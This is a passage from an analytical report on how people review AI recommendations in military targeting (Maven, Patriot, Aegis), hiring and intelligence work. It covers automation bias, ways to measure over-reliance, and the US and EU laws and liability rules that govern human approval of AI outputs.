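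They accept that reflection takes time and that any compulsory exercise can become routine. They propose varying the follow-up questions according to what the reviewer writes, possibly using a language model, although they worry that the person and the model may settle into a comfortable pattern over the years. Too many defeaters could also overload people. When Air France Flight 447 stalled over the Atlantic in 2009, a flurry of alerts made it very hard for the pilots to recognise what was happening.

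Jovchevski and colleagues offer modest experimental support for reflection prompts. As evidence that such mechanisms could help, they cite a 2025 study by Wingerter and colleagues, which tested nudges on people solving reasoning puzzles with generative AI. Solving puzzles is very different from working in a targeting cell, and Jovchevski and colleagues report no trial of defeaters with working reviewers.

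Tesla's driver-assistance software suggests that people may ignore simpler prompts. The driver in the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made alerts more prominent, added checks and could suspend inattentive drivers from using the automatic steering. Kahn and colleagues write that users could ignore some of the new safety features and that the effect of the changes was unclear. American regulators opened a new investigation in April 2024.

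An organisation can test prompts by showing them to a randomly chosen half of its reviewers and comparing over-reliance and under-reliance between the two halves. The earlier reviewer got 162 of 200 cases right, following 75% of the AI's 40 wrong answers and rejecting 5% of its 160 right ones. If the prompts cut her over-reliance to 60% but raised her under-reliance to 12%, she would catch six more errors but reject about 11 more correct answers, so her total would fall to 157. The prompts would have made her slower and less accurate, but they could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

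### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems that track incoming aircraft and missiles and guide weapons to intercept them. Both can operate manually, propose targets for a person to engage, or fire without human input unless a person stops them. Kahn and colleagues compare them because the Army and Navy used similar automation in very different ways.

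Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default mode because crews have very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Training emphasised rote drills over judgement, and the system's success in the 1991 Gulf War gave crews further reason to trust it. The 2003 Patriot accidents killed three people aboard allied aircraft that the system had misidentified.

In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the wrong target. The Army had taught that person, through its doctrine and training, to react quickly and trust the machine. In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board also blamed the displays, the software and the way the Army operated the system.

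The Navy gave people a larger role. On Aegis, several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do it manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be malfunctioning. But it also told crews to assume a contact was an enemy if they were short of time and got no correct response. Doubting the equipment doesn't protect a civilian aircraft if crews are told to treat doubtful contacts as hostile.

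In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, a ship with the Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time and had received warnings of an attack.

This history shows that a similar approval step can work very differently depending on the training and the default. Most review queues allow enough time to make "not approved" the default. A crew with seconds to stop a missile may not have that option, so its training and test results matter even more. The history can't show which service had the better approach, because the accidents were few, the two systems faced different threats, and the Army has also used the Patriot successfully for decades.

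### How Maven changed after Minab

Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven after the school strike. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises the report, says the software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military also added more open-source intelligence and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

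A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but judging how well the software works would also require knowing how many outdated targets it missed.

The automated check could make relying on Maven less dangerous, or it could give people a new reason to rely on it. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old information before it was designed to. Now that it does, they have more reason to expect this, and a target with no flag will look safer than before.

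The result depends on what reviewers do with unflagged targets. Suppose 30 of 1,000 targets are outdated, and reviewers who check every target find half of the outdated ones they see. The table shows how many outdated targets get through, assuming people remove all of those the software flags.

| Automated check | Reviewers still check unflagged targets | Reviewers stop checking them |
|---|---|---|
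| None | 15 | 30 |
| Finds 40% of outdated targets | 9 | 18 |
| Finds 80% of outdated targets | 3 | 6 |

If the software finds 80% of the errors, even complacent reviewers let fewer through than careful reviewers did without it, but if it finds only 40%, complacent reviewers let through more than the original 15. The military could find out which row of the table applies by planting outdated records in a test version of Maven. It could also compare how often analysts open recent images of unflagged targets before and after the change.

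The additional open-source intelligence is probably the most valuable change, because it includes the kind of evidence the target database lacked, such as the school's website. The strengthened refresh procedures could also help if they require someone to look at new evidence rather than confirm the old entry.

Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases by itself. This prevents the software from spreading its own mistakes, but a person has to correct the database after each confirmed flag, or another system may use the same false entry.

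Staff also need to know exactly what the new check covers. People familiar with Palantir's contracts told the Los Angeles Times that users of such tools often understand them differently from how the contract describes them. The screen could show "compared with images up to 3 June; local websites not searched", which is harder to misunderstand than a green tick.

### Keeping reviewers able to work without AI

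A stopping rule is useful only if people can still do the job when the software is off. The Air France crash raised this concern about pilots. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot switched off, and the crew, in responding, stalled the aircraft, which rarely happens in such an automated plane. Kahn and colleagues note that as automation makes flying safer, pilots have fewer chances to practise handling difficult situations.

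Reviewers can lose judgement in the same way. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people who always have the system's guidance get less practice in weighing evidence and detecting errors. They may then lose confidence in their own judgement and become less willing to overrule the software, which gives them even less practice.

Experience offers only limited protection against relying too much on automation. In a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate. Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. A unit that relies on its veterans to catch every error may therefore miss some.

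New reviewers should learn to judge cases without AI before they use it. All reviewers can then spend half a day a month judging cases without AI, about 2.5% of their working time. The cases should have known answers and include some difficult ones, or reviewers will only practise what they can already do. If unaided accuracy keeps falling, half a day isn't enough. These sessions also provide the comparison group for measuring over-reliance, so the organisation doesn't have to pay for one separately.

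### A hiring queue

An employer receives 2,000 applications, and its screening tool recommends 200. The employer sends all 200 for full review, along with 100 chosen at random from the 1,800 the tool rejected. At ten minutes each, the 300 applications take 50 hours to review, so three recruiters who read for six hours a day finish in three days.

Every applicant also answers two questions about the job, and the employer does not give the answers to the tool. A recruiter reads the résumé and the answers without knowing whether the tool recommended the applicant. She decides whether to offer an interview and gives one reason linked to a requirement. Once she has done both, the screen shows the tool's score, how far the score is from the cutoff, and the lines of the résumé that the tool matched to each requirement.

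When she and the tool disagree, another recruiter reads the file without seeing either decision. Forty-five such cases would add seven and a half hours. The employer also puts a few invented applicants in the queue who have high scores but lack an essential qualification, and removes them before sending any invitations. It then compares selection rates between groups.

Each good applicant found among the 100 rejected files represents about 18 among all the applicants the tool rejected. The employer has decided in advance that if it finds five, it will stop using the tool for this vacancy and have people read the other 1,700 rejected files, which would take about 283 hours.

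This review costs more than a traditional skim of all 2,000 résumés, which would take only 33 hours at one minute each. In return, the employer gets a more careful look at 300 applicants and an estimate of how many good applicants the tool rejected. An employer unwilling to pay for this should compare the tool with the skim before assuming the tool saves money.

### An intelligence report

An analyst has used a chatbot to draft a report that a ship is carrying vacuum pumps for a nuclear programme. Armed forces might board the ship because of the report, so it needs a full review, however confident the draft sounds.

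The reviewer receives the original manifest before the draft. She writes down what she thinks the cargo is for and how likely a nuclear use seems, say 10%. She then opens the draft, which gives 90%, and looks for evidence that would justify the difference. The screen shows the date of the manifest and marks the sentences the chatbot wrote. She also sees a list of other industries that buy the same pumps, which is evidence against a nuclear use.

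A colleague in another office checks the buyer and the port records without seeing the draft or the reviewer's estimate. To approve the report, the colleague and the reviewer must each name a document that connects these particular pumps to the nuclear programme. If neither can, the report may say that the ship is carrying pumps but not what they are for.

If the review would take each of them two hours but the ship could reach port in one, the office can send a warning marked "unverified", which commanders may use to follow the ship or contact its captain but not to board it. A commander who wants to board anyway has to record that decision under their own name.

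An office that issues 20 such reports a year has too few to estimate an error rate, and it can't safely plant a false one in a live database. It can instead run exercises on a closed system and stop using chatbots to identify cargo after a single serious mistake, such as a false report reaching a commander who is planning an operation. The office resumes only after it has traced the error and rechecked its earlier reports.

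## The rules that require human review, and who answers for errors

Few laws require an organisation to set up a review like the ones just described. Hiring rules mostly concern the software or the outcome, and the main American policy on autonomy in lethal weapons doesn't cover software that only recommends targets. None of these rules limits how many of an AI's errors a reviewer may miss.

### US discrimination law and the Workday case

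American law forbids employers to treat applicants worse because of their race, sex, age or disability. It also forbids some practices that look neutral but screen out one group much more than another, which lawyers call disparate impact. A plaintiff challenging such a practice doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate, but the employer can defend it by showing it relates to the job. In 2025 President Trump restricted federal enforcement based on disparate impact. Applicants can still sue on that basis, as the law firm Duane Morris explains in its podcast, *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

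An employer can lose such a case even if a recruiter approved every decision. The law therefore covers the combined effect of the software and the recruiter, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether the recruiter catches the software's mistakes.

The leading case on screening software is Mobley v. Workday. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company in 2023. He said its system had rejected him 80 to 100 times, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claim proceed, as Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains.

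Lin accepted that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of the employers. She found it plausible that they had handed their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, this finding depended heavily on how much the software automated and decided.

Workday replies in a court filing that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Figures on how often recruiters overrode the software would help to test this claim. If recruiters almost never did, Workday would find it harder to argue that its customers made the decisions, though the court might not give the figures much weight.

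Lin has since widened the case. In March 2026 she held that the federal age-discrimination law protects applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reports. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that in June she let claims under California law go ahead, partly because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from California.

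More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and refuse a class action that could include millions of applicants. The plaintiffs argue that Workday used the same screening technology for all its customers, so a court can decide once whether the technology discriminates. Workday says that two different companies built the three features at issue, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also told the court that most customers never used the feature that compares skills, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*.

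Both arguments could be partly right. A bias in the scores could affect applicants to every employer that used them, but each employer's threshold would determine how many people the bias kept out of interviews. Lin will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

If Workday persuades the court that its customers made the decisions, those customers may want to blame the software. A Connecticut law in force since October 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

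### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants before using the tool. The auditor calculates adverse impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law sets no minimum ratio. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the tool picks good employees or whether recruiters notice its errors.

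The law applies only if the tool replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that treats the score as one factor among several may conclude that it doesn't need an audit.

This exemption depends on how much weight recruiters give the score, which they may not know themselves. The University of Washington experiment showed that people can make the final decision and still follow the software closely. An employer could therefore sincerely describe the score as a minor factor even though its recruiters follow it most of the time.

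It also makes compliance hard to check from outside. An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool is exempt. To tell which, an inspector would have to examine how the recruiters work. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year, but they deter employers only if the city finds violations. Mills reports that a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement.

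### California's law on firing by software

California's SB 947 comes closer to setting rules for the reviewer. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and from 1 July 2027 it applies to firing and discipline, but not to hiring. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on software for these decisions. An employer that relies "primarily" on software must have a person corroborate the decision, and can't use the output if that person can't confirm it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

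Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that also covered hiring and promotion. He objected that it would have required businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" to give notice (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*).

The new law lets the reviewer corroborate a decision with the same data the software used. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence. A reviewer who opens the employee's file learns that she was on legally protected leave, so the employer can't use the flag. But a reviewer who only rereads the timecards, as the law allows, would confirm that she was absent and might approve her dismissal.

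It doesn't define "primarily", set a minimum review time or require the employer to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. However, once someone shows that the employer used software to make the decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the software or that it followed the rules. An employer without records of the review may struggle to do this.

The civil penalty is only $500 per violation. If a proper check takes $60 of a manager's time, the expected penalty for skipping it exceeds the cost of the check only when the chance of having to pay is above 12%. A court can also award punitive damages and lawyers' fees, which could cost an employer far more. The law doesn't apply where a union contract explicitly waives it and provides other protections, or where a federal defence contract makes the software reasonably necessary.

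### The EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, software that filters job applications, evaluates candidates or influences promotion and dismissal is high-risk. The EU has postponed the duties for these systems until 2 December 2027.

Article 14 requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output, a tendency the article calls automation bias. Under Article 26, employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

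Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to change what reviewers do, since some of the Washington participants followed recommendations they considered poor. An employer could give its recruiters an hour's talk on automation bias without checking whether they catch more errors afterwards. Oversight has to be effective, and a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that it is. An over-reliance rate, measured by planting errors in the AI's recommendations, would be better evidence than a training certificate.

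For some uses of facial recognition, the Act requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for law enforcement. It does not require two people to verify a decision to reject a job applicant.

| Rule | What it requires | Must someone test the tool? | Must someone test the reviewer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US discrimination law | No unjustified disparate impact | Not in advance, but test results can matter in court | No |
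| Local Law 144 | A yearly bias audit and notice to applicants | Yes, for bias | No |
| SB 947 | A person to corroborate firing and discipline based primarily on software | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Oversight by competent people who can override the system | Yes, including for accuracy | Not explicitly |

### What Directive 3000.09 leaves out

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

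The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets themselves, and semi-autonomous ones, which attack targets a person has selected. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive leaves out software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They write that policymakers have paid little attention to this software because they assume it preserves human judgement as long as a person authorises the attack. But by then the software has narrowed the options, and the person may have no time to check them.

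The directive applies to a missile that finds and attacks a tank by itself. It doesn't cover a program that picks out a building for a pilot to bomb, even though an officer who approves the target in 20 seconds may contribute almost nothing to the decision. Witnesses warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not guarantee control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

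Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision support. One named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement. Operators would have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of targeting, and lawyers would have to review the software as they do weapons. The military would also keep the AI's written reasoning.

Naming a person responsible for errors and requiring a legal review would both help. Repeated reviews would add little if they all relied on the same outdated record. The AI's written reasoning could also be misleading, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to buy systems whose written reasoning accurately reflects how they reach their conclusions.

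The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, by contrast, treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than deploying imperfect systems. It aims to give the military new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The case for speed is strong when a target can move, because a staff that takes two days to plan an attack on a missile launcher will probably lose track of it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways accept that faster targeting can give an army a decisive advantage against a capable enemy.

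The argument is much weaker for a building that has been on a target list for ten years. Replacing a model within 30 days also leaves little time to repeat the tests of how well it works and how reviewers respond to it.

### Distinction and precaution

The law of war applies whatever software an army uses. The duty of distinction allows attackers to aim only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. The duty of precaution requires them to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Both duties appear in a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States hasn't ratified it but accepts the basic duties.

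"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A crew under missile attack can do less checking than a staff planning an opening strike. Lack of time is a poor excuse for not checking 1,000 targets if the commander chose the date and the number of targets. Better software can also make more checks feasible. If Maven can compare old and recent images of a site in seconds, a commander has less excuse for not making the comparison.

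A mistaken strike isn't automatically a war crime. Lawyers judge commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time, and criminal responsibility generally depends on what the commander knew or intended. A country can be responsible for breaking the law even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

Attackers must also weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, points out that they do this separately for each strike, so 1,000 strikes in a day could each be lawful and together kill thousands of civilians. Hehir supports the Future of Life Institute's campaign for binding rules on autonomous weapons. Having a reviewer check each target wouldn't prevent those deaths because every strike would pass, so a commander would have to consider the total harm to civilians.

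### What the Red Cross and governments want

International negotiations have concentrated on autonomous weapons. Hehir reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on those that target people, and that 130 governments support a binding agreement. An agreement on weapons that select their own targets might not cover software like Maven. The Red Cross says separately that decision-support systems should help people make decisions under the law of war, not make the decisions for them.

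A political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 comes closer to regulating reviewers. Dozens of countries have endorsed it. It calls for training the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. But it isn't legally binding and doesn't require countries to show that the training worked.

From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require European companies to assign trained people to oversee software that ranks applicants. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it won't require armies to do the same for software that ranks targets.

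### The US defence bill

Congress could add rules through the annual defence bill. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would require human supervision of autonomous weapons and military AI. The military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and collect reports of failures and near misses. The effect on decision support would depend on which systems the final text covers. The draft gives much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds.

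The Senate draft would also seek the release of the Minab report and other investigations of civilian harm. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to hand over the Minab report within 30 days of its completion, according to The Straits Times. In October a Pentagon official said the investigation was still under way, although other officials said it had been nearly complete for months. The 30 days won't begin until the Pentagon declares it complete.

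Neither draft had become law by 28 November, when Congress was still negotiating the final version (Huber, 2026, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*). *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (Legal 500, 2026) describes the bill's future as uncertain, mainly because of disagreements over total spending and Iran.

### Promotion boards

The hiring rules offer little protection to an American soldier whom software removes from a promotion list. Courts have generally held that the main federal law against employment discrimination doesn't cover uniformed personnel. SB 947 applies to employers in California and doesn't cover promotion, and Directive 3000.09 is about weapons.

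Officers have some protection under the federal law on promotion boards, which regulates who sits on a board and what information the members receive. If a board made a material error or lacked important information, a special board can reconsider the officer. Enlisted boards mostly follow each service's own regulations. These procedures were designed for human mistakes, and they help only candidates who can find out that something went wrong. A sergeant who never learns that software removed her file before the board met can't point to the error. A useful rule would require the service to tell her, and to have someone outside the office that runs the software audit the rejected files.

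### The person who clicked "approve"

When a bad recommendation causes harm, the easiest person to blame is the one who approved it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone" in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and Elish argued that a person in a complex automated system can similarly end up absorbing the blame when the whole system fails, even if that person had little control over it.

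*Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, applies this idea to human review. If an organisation overloads its reviewers and does nothing about automation bias, blaming the final approver may be unfair and leave the real problem unsolved. For example, the Patriot operators who confirmed the wrong targets in 2003 had acted as the Army trained them to.

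One argument for making a named decision-maker responsible, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose, is that people check less carefully when they can assume a colleague will do it. Skitka's accountability experiment offers some support, but its participants had the correct information in front of them. A reviewer who lacks the time or evidence to check a case may protect herself by rejecting anything doubtful, including many correct outputs.

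The two arguments are compatible if the named person controls the conditions of the review. This person would usually be the commander who sets the number of targets and the deadline, or the manager who decides how many applications each recruiter reads. The reviewer would still answer for ignoring evidence she had time to read.

### Dividing responsibility

Several people can be responsible for the same error, since each may have had a chance to prevent it. The records in the last column would help an investigator decide how much each person contributed.

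| Who might be responsible | Reason to blame them | Likely defence | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who approved the output | She had contrary evidence and ignored it | She had no time, evidence or authority to object | What the screen showed, what she opened, how long she had and how many cases were waiting |
| The commander or employer | They set a pace that made proper checks impossible | Nobody told them the reviewers couldn't keep up | Orders, quotas, staffing requests and overridden warnings |
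| The owner of the data | They left a false or outdated entry in place | Nobody sent them the correction | The date of each source, every correction submitted and who received it |
| The vendor | The product failed, or the vendor knew about a danger and kept quiet | Customers used it for something it wasn't designed to do | The contract, test results, software version and warnings to customers |

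Palantir, Maven's vendor, denies responsibility for the data behind the Minab strike. If its contract didn't include identifying outdated intelligence, it may not have broken any promise. But an investigator should also ask whether the company knew that users expected Maven to do this, and whether it corrected them.

American military contractors also have a special legal defence against some claims over defective designs, which the Supreme Court set out in Boyle v. United Technologies, a 1988 case about a helicopter. The defence applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the company warned the government of dangers that only the company knew about. It is unclear how this would apply to software that the vendor keeps changing after delivery. At a minimum, both sides would need to save each version's specifications and warnings.

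Incomplete records can make the moral crumple zone worse. If the log contains only a name, a time and the word "approved", the reviewer looks solely responsible. California employers will state in the required notice that a person corroborated the decision, but not how long the reviewer had or what she read. The records in the Senate draft would show how the software selected a target, but might not show how many other targets the officer had to review that hour.

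The organisation should record the reviewer's working conditions along with her decision. It should also keep the exact output she saw, because a later version of the software may produce a different one. It should give a copy of these records to someone outside the unit, such as an inspector general or an employer's independent auditor. Otherwise, the commander or manager who set the reviewer's pace may also control the evidence about it.
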